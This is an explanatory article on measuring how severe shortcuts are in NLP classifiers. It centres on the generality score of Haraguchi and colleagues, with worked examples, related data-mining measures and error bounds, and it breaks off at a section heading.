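# Measuring the generality of a model's input-output pattern as a proxy for how severe a shortcut is

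## What is a shortcut, and what would make one severe?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data from other sources. For example, a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative may label every review containing the word "Spielberg" positive, because most of the training reviews that mentioned Steven Spielberg praised the film. This rule keeps working on other reviews from the same website but fails on news articles, which mention Spielberg for many reasons.

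Researchers can search a trained model for such rules automatically, and the searches return long lists. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, proposed grading each rule by collecting inputs that contain its cue from a new source and measuring the share to which the model gives the associated label. They call this share generality and use it as a proxy for the shortcut's severity. How well it works as a proxy depends partly on what "severe" means, and the word could refer to at least three different quantities.

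### Working here and failing there

The Spielberg example goes back at least to *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), which contrasts the director's name with a word like "wonderful". Both words predict a positive review, but only "wonderful" expresses praise. The paper's rule of thumb is to ask whether, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. "Spielberg" fails this test because replacing it with another director's name should not change the review's verdict.

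As Wang and Culotta point out, a correlation of this sort often does no damage to accuracy, since the test data usually contain the same correlation as the training data. The trouble starts when the data change, for instance when Spielberg makes a bad film and the negative reviews come in with the name in them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, illustrate the failure with a review that calls Spielberg a great storyteller and then complains that this time the film fell flat. The classifier in their example labels it positive. (The review also contains the word "great", so one such case cannot settle which word did the work.)

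*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition. A shortcut is a rule that performs well on in-distribution data, meaning data from the same source as the training data, but poorly on out-of-distribution data, meaning data for the same task from a different source. The paper's toy example is a model that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. The model can therefore solve the task in at least three ways, by using shape, using position or counting white pixels. All three rules give the right answers on test pictures from the same pool, so those pictures can't show which rule the model learned. Moving the shapes makes the position rule fail, and randomising their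 size makes the pixel-counting rule fail.

People expect shape to be the right answer, but nothing in the training pictures marks it as such. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, makes the same point with photographs of birds. Waterbirds mostly appear against water, and a model that uses only the background is taking a shortcut if the task is to classify the bird. If the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant evidence. The survey also separates two terms that many papers use interchangeably. A spurious correlation is a link in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on that correlation, so a dataset can hold many spurious correlations that a given model never picks up.

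The two-part definition says whether a rule is a shortcut. It does not say how bad a shortcut it is.

### Two tasks and three datasets

Most of the research on grading shortcuts in text uses two tasks, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. In sentiment analysis, the model labels a text positive or negative, or in some datasets neutral. In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though it shares the same words with the hypothesis.

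Three inference datasets recur:

- MNLI, the usual training set, comes from Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*: 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, with hypotheses by paid crowd workers.
- ANLI, by Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, consists of pairs that people wrote in order to fool a trained model, in three rounds of rising difficulty.
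- HANS, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, consists of pairs from sentence templates in which the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise, and in half of which the premise does not entail it.

The way Williams and colleagues collected MNLI partly explains one much-studied shortcut. They gave each worker a premise and asked for one sentence that is definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that is definitely incorrect. A quick way to write a definitely incorrect sentence is to negate something. Words such as "never", "no" and "nothing" are therefore disproportionately common in the sentences labelled "contradiction", and a model can learn to give that answer when the input contains one of them.

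### Patterns and how often they occur

An input-output pattern pairs a trigger in the input with the label that the model tends to give when the trigger is present. Haraguchi and colleagues call this an inference pattern and write it with an arrow, as in "never" → contradiction. The trigger can be one word, a set of words, or a property of the whole input, such as high word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Not every pattern is a shortcut; "wonderful" → positive, for example, is mostly sensible.

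In a small invented dataset of 1,000 sentence pairs, 40 of the hypotheses contain the trigger "never". The trigger's coverage, which is the share of all inputs that contain it, is therefore 4%. If the model answers "contradiction" on 350 of the 1,000 pairs, the base rate is 35%. The base rate is how often the model gives that label over the whole dataset, with or without the trigger, and it can be compared with how often the model gives the label on the 40 pairs with "never". If the model also answered "contradiction" on 14 of those 40, which is 35%, the word would make no visible difference.

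Prevalence is similar to coverage but refers to the training data. It is the share of training examples that carry the cue, and an experimenter usually sets it. To study how a model picks up a shortcut, an experimenter might add the word "never" to 100 of 2,000 training pairs, for a prevalence of 5%. This doesn't determine the coverage of "never" in the data the model is given later.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) measures coverage within a single label rather than over all inputs. Suppose 330 of the 1,000 pairs really are contradictions and 30 of those contain "never". The pattern's coverage is then 30 out of 330, or about 9%, while the count over all inputs gives 4%. Both figures are correct, but they are not comparable.

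### Why grade shortcuts at all

A measure of severity is useful in practice because searches for shortcuts can return long lists of candidates. UNMASK, the search system of Ravuru and Srivastava, uses a language model to propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks whether an input contains the pattern. On MNLI it began with 625 candidates. Removing duplicates and faulty checks left 172, and statistical tests followed by a ranking cut these to ten. The ranking favors patterns that are common and strongly associated with a label in the training data. This helps find possible shortcuts, but it does not measure how much relying on any of them would hurt the model's performance once the data change.

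Some shortcuts may do almost no harm. Haraguchi and colleagues state that a known shortcut is not a concern as long as it has little effect on the model's robustness. Wang and colleagues note earlier evidence that removing spurious correlations can sometimes lower a model's accuracy, so a developer who tries to remove every suspected shortcut may end up with a worse model. Developers therefore need a measure of severity to decide which shortcuts to address first.

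### Three meanings of "severe"

A shortcut's severity can be defined in three ways, and the same pattern can be severe under one definition but not another. Severity can mean the number of extra errors the shortcut causes on a given dataset, the error rate on the group of inputs the model handles worst, or the errors that would follow if the data shifted so that the cue became common or became associated with the opposite label.

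Suppose a sentiment model has the pattern "Spielberg" → positive, and we test it on 10,000 reviews. The name appears in 100 of them, 90 positive and 10 negative. The model labels all 90 positive reviews correctly but labels 9 of the 10 negative ones positive. On the other 9,900 reviews, its error rate is 4% for both positive and negative reviews. For comparison, we assume that the same model without the shortcut would have a 4% error rate on every kind of review.

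The model with the shortcut makes 9 + 396 = 405 errors and the comparison model makes 400. The shortcut therefore adds only five errors per 10,000 reviews, and few developers would spend much time fixing it. If only 3 of the 100 Spielberg reviews were negative, the shortcut would prevent about one error, because calling every Spielberg review positive would be wrong 3% of the time, while the comparison model is wrong 4% of the time.

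Measuring accuracy by group gives a different result. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides a dataset by label and cue, which here gives four groups: positive and negative reviews, with and without the name. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. For the invented model, that group is the negative Spielberg reviews, where accuracy is 10%. For someone who cares about those reviews in particular, the model is nearly always wrong. The worst group can also be one without the cue. For example, the paper mentions contradictions without any negation word, which a model may miss if it has learned to rely on negation words to detect contradictions.

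Such groups can be very small in real data as well. In the version of MNLI that Sagawa and colleagues train on, the smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of 206,175 examples, or about 0.7%. A model could get all of them wrong and its average accuracy would barely change.

The table shows what happens when the data shifts but the model stays the same. Each group's error rate is fixed, and the rows differ only in how many reviews mention Spielberg and what share of those reviews are negative.

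| 10,000 reviews in which... | Reviews with the name | Of these, negative | Total errors | Error rate in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the name is rare and mostly goes with praise (the original test) | 100 | 10 | 405 (4.1%) | 90% |
| the name is common and mostly goes with praise | 3,000 | 300 | 550 (5.5%) | 90% |
| the name is rare and mostly goes with complaint | 100 | 90 | 477 (4.8%) | 90% |
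| the name is common and mostly goes with complaint | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,710 (27.1%) | 90% |

The comparison model makes 400 errors in every row. The same shortcut, in the same model, adds 5 errors in one row and 2,310 in another. The last row represents a bad Spielberg film that everybody reviews. The shortcut does serious damage only when the cue both becomes common and reverses its meaning. If the cue becomes common but keeps its meaning, it mostly leads the model to the right answer, and if it reverses its meaning but stays rare, it affects few reviews.

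The arithmetic behind the table is a weighted average. Write $q_g$ for the share of the data in group $g$ and $e_g$ for the model's error rate there. The total error rate is

$$E=\sum_g q_g\,e_g,$$

and if the shares change to $q'_g$ while the error rates stay put, the total changes by

$$E'-E=\sum_g (q'_g-q_g)\,e_g.$$

According to *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), this depends on how far the groups' shares move, how much their error rates differ, and whether the shares move towards the groups with more errors or away from them. Severity after a shift therefore can't be calculated until somebody specifies the shift. A developer who expects the second row and one who expects the fourth will disagree about the same model, even though both have calculated correctly.

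Changing the proportions of the groups cannot raise the total error rate above the worst group's, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Sagawa and colleagues use this to define the worst case over all possible mixtures of groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) likewise treats worst-group accuracy as a guide to performance when the test data lean heavily towards the hardest group. For the Spielberg model, the highest possible error rate is 90%. It would reach that rate on a dataset containing only negative Spielberg reviews, which is rather unlikely in practice.

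The bound holds only while the distribution of data within each group stays the same. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) distinguishes subpopulation shift, which involves groups that differ in whether the cue points to the right label, from domain shift, in which the test data come from a new source. For example, a model may be trained on tissue images from three hospitals and tested on images from a fourth. The fourth hospital may prepare its slides differently, and then the error rates $e_g$ can change along with the shares. Moving from film reviews to news articles is also a domain shift, so an error rate measured on the reviews may not apply to the articles.

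## How is generality computed, and what did the first study find?

Haraguchi and colleagues introduced generality because the leading search method of the time, by Wang and colleagues, found shortcuts but didn't rate how severe they were. Wang and colleagues' method flags words that matter to a model on one dataset but not on another, then checks those words by replacing them with synonyms.

Haraguchi and colleagues also objected that the earlier method, by Wang and colleagues, excludes words that stay useful across datasets, such as "good" and "bad", because it treats them as genuine evidence. A word can be relevant to the label without being enough to determine it. For example, a model that looks only at the word "good" will misread "This movie is not good". The 2023 method therefore keeps such words as candidate shortcuts.

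Three of the four authors had already published a shorter version in Japanese in March 2023 (原口, 白井 and 井之上, *一般性を考慮した言語処理モデルのShortcut Reasoningの自動検出*). There, they used generality only to measure whether a candidate was regular enough to call a pattern. By December, they were also using the score, computed with the same formula, as a proxy for severity.

### Finding candidate patterns

The method needs a trained model, an in-distribution dataset and an out-of-distribution dataset. It begins with an algorithm called input reduction, which takes one in-distribution input and masks its tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time, leaving each one masked. The model predicts a label again after each step. When the label changes, the algorithm undoes the last mask and returns the tokens still visible, paired with the label the model gave before the change.

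Suppose a sentiment model labels "I don't like this phone" negative. Masking "phone", then "this", then "I" doesn't change the label. Masking "like" as well leaves only "don't" and flips the label to positive, so the algorithm returns the pattern "don't", "like" → negative.

Masking tokens in a different order could leave different words at the end. Trying every combination would take too long, since a 20-token sentence has more than a million. Haraguchi and colleagues mask tokens from least to most important, which takes at most 20 new predictions for the same sentence. They rank the tokens with integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token contributed to a prediction. It moves the input in small steps from a blank baseline to the real sentence and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each token along the way.

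Sometimes the label never flips, and the algorithm returns the last visible token anyway. The paper acknowledges that such a pattern isn't guaranteed to be genuine. This matters most for one-word patterns, because the search can return "worst" → negative whether masking "worst" changed the label or nothing did.

### Scoring a pattern

Write a pattern as $p = w \rightarrow l$, where $w$ is the trigger and $l$ is the label, and write $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives to input $x$. Let $E_{\text{out}}(w)$ be the set of out-of-distribution inputs that contain the trigger. Generality is the percentage of these that the model labels $l$:

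$$g(p)=\frac{\sum_{x\in E_{\text{out}}(w)}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=l]}{|E_{\text{out}}(w)|}\times 100$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the numerator is a count. The formula does not use the correct label.

### Deciding which patterns are shortcuts

Haraguchi and colleagues also apply the two-part definition of a shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues, since a high score alone does not make a pattern a shortcut. They quantify each part of the definition.

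For the in-distribution half, they collect the in-distribution inputs that contain the trigger, $E_{\text{in}}(w)$, and compute

$$\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(p)=\frac{\sum_{x\in E_{\text{in}}(w)}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=l \text{ and } l=y]}{\sum_{x\in E_{\text{in}}(w)}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=l]}\times 100,$$

where $y$ is the correct label. This is not accuracy in the usual sense, because the bottom of the fraction counts only inputs to which the model already gave the pattern's label. If 100 inputs contain the trigger and the model gives the label to just three of them, correctly each time, the score is 100%. The model's answers on the other 97 have no effect on it. A high score therefore means that the label is usually right when the model gives it. It doesn't mean that the model often gives it.

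For the out-of-distribution half, they compare the model's F1 score on inputs with the trigger to its F1 score on the whole out-of-distribution dataset, $D_{\text{out}}$:

$$\Delta(p)=F_1(E_{\text{out}}(w),f)-F_1(D_{\text{out}},f)$$

F1 measures correctness, penalising both wrongly giving a label and failing to give it. For a single label it equals $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ counts the inputs that correctly received the label, $FP$ those that wrongly received it, and $FN$ those that should have received it but did not. A negative $\Delta$ means the model does worse than usual when the trigger is present.

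Unlike the in-distribution score, $\Delta$ covers every input with the trigger, including those the model gave another label. Part of a drop can therefore come from mistakes unrelated to the pattern.

A pattern counts as a shortcut if it passes all three tests:

$$g(p)>50,\qquad \text{acc}_{\text{in}}(p)>70,\qquad \Delta(p)<-5 \text{ points}$$

These cut-offs were chosen by hand. The only requirements are that the in-distribution threshold lie above chance, which is 33% with three labels, and that the F1 threshold lie below zero. The March version had a looser test for the in-distribution half, which required only that the pattern's label match the correct label of the one input that produced the pattern.

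### A calculation by hand

The twelve sentences below are invented. A two-label sentiment model was trained on tweets, and we test the pattern "perfect" → positive on product reviews.

| Source | Sentence | Model's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | What a perfect morning at the beach | positive | positive |
| Tweet | This song is perfect | positive | positive |
| Tweet | We had perfect weather for the match | positive | positive |
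| Tweet | Far from a perfect game, but we won | negative | positive |
| Review | A perfect gift for my sister | positive | positive |
| Review | It is a perfect fit and came quickly | positive | positive |
| Review | It was perfect until it broke on day two | positive | negative |
| Review | Looks perfect in the photo, useless in the kitchen | positive | negative |
| Review | I did not expect a perfect kettle, but this one leaks | negative | negative |
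| Review | Works well and looks good | positive | positive |
| Review | The handle came off | negative | negative |
| Review | It stopped charging after a week | negative | negative |

Five of the eight reviews contain "perfect", and the model labels four of those five positive. Generality is 4/5, or 80%.

All four tweets contain the word. The model correctly labels three of them positive, so the in-distribution score is 3/3, or 100%. It wrongly labels the tweet about the game negative, but the score counts only tweets the model labels positive, so this mistake doesn't affect it. Ordinary accuracy on the four tweets would be 75%.

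To find the F1 change, we take the plain average of the two labels' F1 scores on each set of reviews. On the five reviews with "perfect", the model predicts positive correctly twice and incorrectly twice, so F1 for positive is 4/6, or 66.7%. It identifies one negative review and misses two, so F1 for negative is 2/4, or 50%. The average is 58.3%. On all eight reviews, F1 is 6/8 for each label, so the average is 75%. The change is 58.3 − 75 = −16.7 points.

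The pattern passes all three tests and counts as a shortcut. In a real run it would not have reached the tests, because it matches only five reviews and the paper's minimum is 100.

### The experiment

Haraguchi and colleagues tested the method on two publicly available classifiers built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that developers adapt to particular tasks. For natural language inference, the in-distribution data came from MNLI and the out-of-distribution data from ANLI. They say they used the third round of ANLI, which has 100,459 training pairs.

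For sentiment analysis, the model was trained on tweets from TweetEval, and the new data were English Amazon reviews. The reviews have star ratings rather than sentiment labels, so four or five stars counted as positive, three as neutral, and one or two as negative.

For each task, they ran input reduction on 1,000 randomly chosen in-distribution inputs, once with training data and once with test data. They included training data because they reasoned that a model's habits come from the examples it learned from. They then discarded every pattern whose trigger appeared in fewer than 100 out-of-distribution inputs to make the generality scores more reliable.

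Nobody knows all the shortcuts in a RoBERTa model, so the results could not be checked against a complete list. The study instead used tasks with well-documented shortcuts and tested whether the method would rediscover them.

### The eight published patterns

The December paper includes a table of eight examples. The authors chose them for their high generality, high in-distribution scores and large F1 drops, so they are not representative of everything the search found. Each trigger for natural language inference also includes the marker that separates the premise from the hypothesis, but the table omits this marker.

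| Task | Pattern | Generality | In-distribution score | F1 change | Matching inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | "never" → contradiction | 80.3 | 99.3 | −9.0 | 1,515 |
| Inference | "soon" → neutral | 64.1 | 100.0 | −6.5 | 142 |
| Inference | "is", "always" → neutral | 60.8 | 96.6 | −5.2 | 102 |
| Inference | "not" → contradiction | 55.0 | 94.5 | −55.6 | 8,708 |
| Sentiment | "worst" → negative | 97.5 | 81.7 | −25.4 | 158 |
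| Sentiment | "Excellent" → positive | 96.2 | 100.0 | −7.2 | 184 |
| Sentiment | "Perfect" → positive | 96.0 | 88.6 | −12.9 | 324 |
| Sentiment | "poor" → negative | 87.1 | 76.0 | −12.9 | 458 |

The heading of the last column in the paper describes these as counts of in-distribution inputs, which is probably a mistake. The March version has the same counts for five of the same patterns and defines them on the out-of-distribution data, where the minimum of 100 also applies. If these are out-of-distribution counts, "not" appears in about 8.7% of the ANLI pairs and "never" in 1.5%. The sentiment counts are harder to explain. The Amazon training set has 200,000 reviews, and 158 with the word "worst" would be fewer than one in a thousand. That seems low for product reviews, so the counts may come from a smaller sample.

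The rediscovered shortcuts are the negation words. When "never" appeared in an ANLI hypothesis, the model answered "contradiction" four times out of five. Most triggers in this task came from the hypothesis and only a few from the premise, which fits earlier evidence that models can often predict the answer from the hypothesis alone.

The paper lists "soon" → neutral and "is", "always" → neutral as previously unknown. The March version has two more, "is", "popular" → neutral, with a generality of 85.3, and "as", "well" → neutral, with 60.9. The paper doesn't trace where these patterns came from, but one plausible source is how crowd workers wrote the MNLI sentences. An easy way to write a sentence that might be true is to add a detail the premise leaves open, such as when something will happen or whether people like it.

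In sentiment analysis, nearly every shortcut contained a word that really does express sentiment, which Wang and colleagues' method would tend to set aside as genuine. Haraguchi and colleagues attribute the failures to three-star reviews, which often mix praise and complaint, as in "I hate the wrapping, but it works pretty well." The model seems to pick up one sentiment and ignore the other. They found no sentiment pattern based on an irrelevant cue like "Spielberg" → positive, the kind that motivated the work. They suggest that swapping the roles of the two datasets might have given a different result.

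The large F1 drops for sentiment may not mean many wrong answers. The model's F1 on all the Amazon reviews was 60.3, so a drop of 25.4 puts the reviews containing "worst" at 34.9. If F1 here were the share of correct answers, the model would have to be wrongly labeling at least 62% of those reviews negative. It is hard to believe that so many reviews containing "worst" have three or more stars.

A likelier explanation is that F1 was averaged equally over the three labels, although the paper's formula doesn't specify this. That average can fall sharply when one label dominates. For example, if 100 reviews contain the trigger, of which 90 are negative, five neutral and five positive, a model that labels them all negative is right 90% of the time. Its F1 is 94.7 for negative and zero for each of the other labels, so the average is 31.6. That would be 28.7 points below the overall 60.3, a larger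 drop than the published figure for "worst".

Small differences in the trigger also affect the score. The March table lists "Poor" with 169 matching inputs and a generality of 95.3, while the December table lists "poor" with 458 inputs and a generality of 87.1. The method apparently treats them as separate triggers. Perhaps "Poor" appears in reviews that open with a blunt verdict, such as "Poor quality", while "poor" appears in more varied sentences.

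The study found no significant difference between patterns from training data and patterns from test data. The two searches turned up the same kinds of words, but the exact patterns often differed, and only "never", "soon" and "not" appeared in both. A random sample of 1,000 inputs is therefore enough to show what sort of cue a model relies on, but a pattern's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

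### The figure for "not"

The table's F1 change for "not" is −55.6, more than twice the size of the next largest. The model's F1 on ANLI as a whole was 77.8, so its F1 on pairs with "not" would be 22.2, below the 33 or so expected from random guessing among three equally common labels. The authors use this row as evidence that negation misleads the model, but they don't comment on the size of the drop.

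The March version by 原口 and colleagues also lists the pattern "not", with the same 8,708 matching inputs and almost the same generality, 54.5, but an F1 change of −22.8. The F1 changes for the other four patterns in both tables also differ between March and December, but by at most 4.7 points, compared with 32.8 for "not".

The most likely explanation is a misprint. If the model's F1 on the pairs with "not" was 55.6, the change would be 55.6 − 77.8 = −22.2, very close to the March figure. Somebody may have entered the F1 score instead of the difference and put a minus sign in front of it. This is a guess, and the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of conference papers, lists no correction for the paper by Haraguchi and colleagues.

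Both figures are well past the five-point threshold, so the pattern counts as a shortcut either way. The choice between them matters when using the table to check whether generality correlates with harm, because if the figure is −55.6, the pattern with the lowest generality has by far the largest drop.

### What the authors say the method cannot do

The method handles only triggers made of tokens. It cannot represent, for example, high word overlap between premise and hypothesis, one of the best-known cues in natural language inference. 原口 and colleagues note that a model's general reliance on the hypothesis is a similarly abstract pattern. The large number of triggers that came from hypotheses suggested this reliance, but the search could not return it as a result.

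The method also needs two labelled datasets for the same task from different sources, which are hard to find for some tasks and for languages with few resources. The paper suggests that a large language model could write the out-of-distribution examples. Input reduction works only if the model has a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. RoBERTa has one because it learned by filling in hidden words, but many models that learn by predicting the next word do not.

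Haraguchi and colleagues hoped to extend the method to reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage. Haraguchi's master's thesis, 原口 (2024), *言語モデルの推論能力に関する研究*, looks for shortcuts in that task by damaging the input instead of extracting patterns. The system it tested had a component that picks out the relevant parts of the passage, and its accuracy held up even when the words of the question or passage were in random order. This is good evidence that the component wasn't reading in any ordinary sense, but the experiment doesn't produce a trigger whose generality one could score.

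The first limitation listed in the paper is the lack of a procedure for validating the shortcuts that the search finds. Rediscovering "never" and "not" is some evidence that the search works, but the experiment never compared the generality scores with an independent measure of harm, so it gives no evidence that a pattern with a generality of 80 is more severe than one with 60.

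## What does a generality score say, and what does it leave out?

Generality is the percentage of inputs containing the trigger to which the model gives the pattern's label, so it does not depend on how many inputs contain the trigger. If a trigger occurs in 200 inputs and the model gives the label to 160 of them, the score is 80. The score is also 80 if a trigger occurs in 20,000 inputs and the model gives the label to 16,000 of them.

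In the results of Haraguchi and colleagues, "worst" → negative scores 97.5 and "not" → contradiction scores 55.0, but the model gave the label only about 154 times for the first pattern and about 4,790 times for the second. The two patterns come from different tasks, but they show how little the score depends on the number of inputs affected. The paper requires a pattern to match at least 100 inputs, but above that minimum the number of matches has no effect on the score.

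### Older names for the same rate

Data miners used this rate thirty years earlier. In *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993) searched supermarket records for rules such as "90% of the purchases that include bread and butter also include milk", and called the 90% the rule's confidence. If we replace "include milk" with "get the label 'contradiction' from the model", confidence becomes generality.

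They define a rule's support as the share of all purchases that include bread, butter and milk together. For an input-output pattern with coverage $c$ and generality $g$, this is

$$\text{support}=c\times g.$$

Agrawal and colleagues warn against confusing support with confidence. They discard rules with low support, partly for statistical reasons and partly because a shop has little use for a rule about a handful of purchases. Similarly, a developer deciding which shortcut to fix first has little use for a pattern that covers only a handful of inputs.

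*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) is more closely related, because it also studies a model's answers. It explains a single prediction by finding a rule that is almost enough to determine the model's answer, such as "the review contains 'not' and 'bad'". The method keeps the words in the rule, swaps the others for random similar words and measures how often the model still gives the same label, which the paper calls precision. Like generality, precision ignores whether the label is correct. But it uses variations on one input, while generality uses real inputs from a new source.

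A rule that repeats the entire input always has perfect precision, but it applies to almost nothing else. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore look for the rule with the largest coverage, the share of the data it applies to, among those with a precision of at least 95%. They tested these rules on new rows from three tabular datasets, with three models for each. Average precision varied little, from 93.4% to 99.7%, but average coverage varied 26-fold, from 1.1% to 28.6%.

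### Two meanings of "generality"

Subgroup discovery is a branch of data mining that looks for groups in which some property is unusually common. In this field, "generality" usually means the size of the group. Klösgen (1999), in *Experiences with Knowledge Discovery Paradigms*, scores a group by

$$Q=\sqrt{g}\,(p-p_0),$$

where $p$ is the share of the group that has the property, $p_0$ is the share in the whole population and $g$ is the group's size, which the paper calls its generality. The generality of Haraguchi and colleagues, which they also write as $g$, corresponds to Klösgen's $p$.

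Weighted relative accuracy, a measure from Lavrač, Flach and Zupan (1999), in *Rule Evaluation Measures*, uses the size itself instead of its square root. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) describes it as the most common choice when the property is a single number. For a rule with condition $B$ and class $H$, it equals

$$p(B)\,\bigl(p(H\mid B)-p(H)\bigr).$$

*Predictive Performance of Weighted Relative Accuracy* (Todorovski, Flach and Lavrač, 2000) uses "generality" to mean a rule's coverage, $p(B)$. The 2023 score leaves coverage out.

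"Coverage" also has two meanings. In Klösgen's software, coverage of the target group is the share of cases with the property that fall inside the subgroup. Ravuru and Srivastava use a similar count within one label.

| Quantity | Haraguchi and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues | Ribeiro and colleagues | Klösgen | Todorovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among cases that meet the condition, the share with the label or property | generality | confidence | precision | $p$ | rule accuracy |
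| How many cases meet the condition | no term | support of the condition | coverage | generality | generality |

A "highly general" pattern may be one that the model follows nearly every time or one whose trigger appears in most inputs. The word "the" is highly general in Klösgen's sense because it is so common, but it is unlikely to be highly general in the 2023 sense, which would require the model to predict the same label nearly every time "the" appears.

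Todorovski and colleagues include size in the score because a very specific rule can easily look accurate. They tested the effect by adding weighted relative accuracy to CN2, a program that learns classification rules, and running it on 23 datasets. In one version, the average number of rules fell from 42.9 to 4.8, while the average error on unseen examples rose from 14.9% to 19.7%. Weighting by size removed many unneeded rules, but evidently also some useful narrow ones.

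### Correcting for the base rate

The subgroup measures also subtract the overall rate, and generality does not. A generality of 55 means little if the model gives the same label to half of all inputs anyway. Let $b$ be the base rate, measured on the same out-of-distribution dataset. There are two simple corrections:

$$\text{excess}=g-b,\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{g}{b}.$$

A generality of 55% is 5 points above a base rate of 50%, or 1.1 times as high. It is 35 points above a base rate of 20%, or 2.75 times as high. Data miners call the ratio lift, and *Subgroup Discovery* (Atzmueller, 2015) calls the difference added value.

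The correction affects the cut-off of 50 that Haraguchi and colleagues use. If a model uses three labels equally often, an irrelevant word should score about 33, well below 50. But if the model gives one label to 60% of the new inputs, an irrelevant word will score about 60 and pass. Even a word that makes that label less likely could pass with a score of 55. The paper reports no base rates, so readers cannot correct its published scores.

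Atzmueller notes that the excess and the ratio put groups in the same order. This holds when all the patterns have the same label, because they share a base rate, but it can fail across labels. Suppose one trigger raises a rare label from 10% to 30% and another raises a common label from 50% to 80%. The first trigger has the larger ratio (3.0 against 1.6), but the second has the larger excess (30 points against 20). Todorovski and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that a rule predicting a rare class can beat the low base rate and still be wrong most of the time.

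The excess is easier to interpret as a number of inputs. If 400 inputs contain the trigger and the excess is 30 points, the model gives the label to 120 more of them than it would at the base rate. These extra labels may not be errors. The excess also doesn't show that the trigger caused them, since other words that occur alongside the trigger may have.

Very common triggers need more care, because the base rate includes the inputs with the trigger. If $h$ is the rate at which the model gives the label to inputs without the trigger, then $b=cg+(1-c)h$, and

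$$g-b=(1-c)(g-h).$$

The excess nearly equals the difference between inputs with and without the trigger when the trigger appears in 2% of inputs, but it is only a fifth of that difference when the trigger appears in 80%. Comparing $g$ with $h$ directly is better for common triggers.

The score of a trigger with several words doesn't show whether all of them are needed. The pattern "is", "always" → neutral scored 60.8, but "always" alone might have scored just as high. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups of inputs on which a classifier does unusually well or badly, includes a correction for this from earlier research. The correction subtracts from each pattern's score the highest score among its broader versions. Here, those would be "is" alone and "always" alone, so the pair would keep a high score only if it scored much higher than either word did.

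### How generality limits the error rate

None of these corrections uses the correct answers. To bound the model's error rate, we need both the generality score and the true label rate $q$, which is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the pattern's label is correct.

Suppose 200 inputs contain the trigger, the generality is 97.5%, and the true label rate is 90%. The model gives the label to 195 inputs, but the label is correct for only 180 of the 200, so the model makes at least 15 errors. It makes the most errors if the five inputs it didn't label should all have had the label. In that case, it gives the label correctly to 175 inputs and wrongly to 20, and the five missed inputs bring the total to 25 errors. The error rate is therefore between 7.5% and 12.5%.

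For the general case, write $g$ and $q$ as fractions, and let $a$ be the share of inputs with the trigger where the model gives the label and the label is correct. The model wrongly gives the label on a share $g-a$ and wrongly withholds it on a share $q-a$. If the task has more than two labels, the model can also confuse the other labels with each other. The error rate $\varepsilon$ on these inputs therefore satisfies

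$$(g-a)+(q-a)\;\le\;\varepsilon\;\le\;1-a.$$

The overlap $a$ cannot be larger than $g$ or $q$. It also cannot be smaller than $g+q-1$, because two shares that add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the amount over 1. Putting the largest possible $a$ on the left and the smallest on the right gives

$$|g-q|\;\le\;\varepsilon\;\le\;1-\max(0,\;g+q-1).$$

High generality alone therefore does not imply harm. The error rate can be anywhere from zero to 5% if $g$ and $q$ are both 97.5%, and anywhere from zero to 100% if both are 50%. At 100% generality, the error rate is exactly $1-q$, so the model could be always right or always wrong on these inputs, depending on $q$.

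In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) show where real models can fall within these limits. They trained BERT and its later relative RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where every pair has high word overlap but only half are entailments. BERT got 99.2% of the entailed pairs right but only 12.9% of the others. RoBERTa got 99.9% and 56.2%.

We can calculate generality from these accuracies. BERT predicted "entailment" on 99.2% of one half and 87.1% of the other, so the pattern high word overlap → entailment has a generality of about 93%. The true label rate is 50%, so the error rate must be at least 43%, and it was 44%. For RoBERTa, generality is about 72%, and the minimum and actual error rates are both 22%. The minimum is a good estimate here because nearly all the errors were wrong predictions of "entailment". HANS is built to provoke this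 error, so the minimum may be a worse estimate on other datasets.

These limits are mainly useful for interpreting a published score, or when the true label rate comes from a separate estimate. A developer who has the correct answer for each input can count the errors instead.

### Two triggers compared

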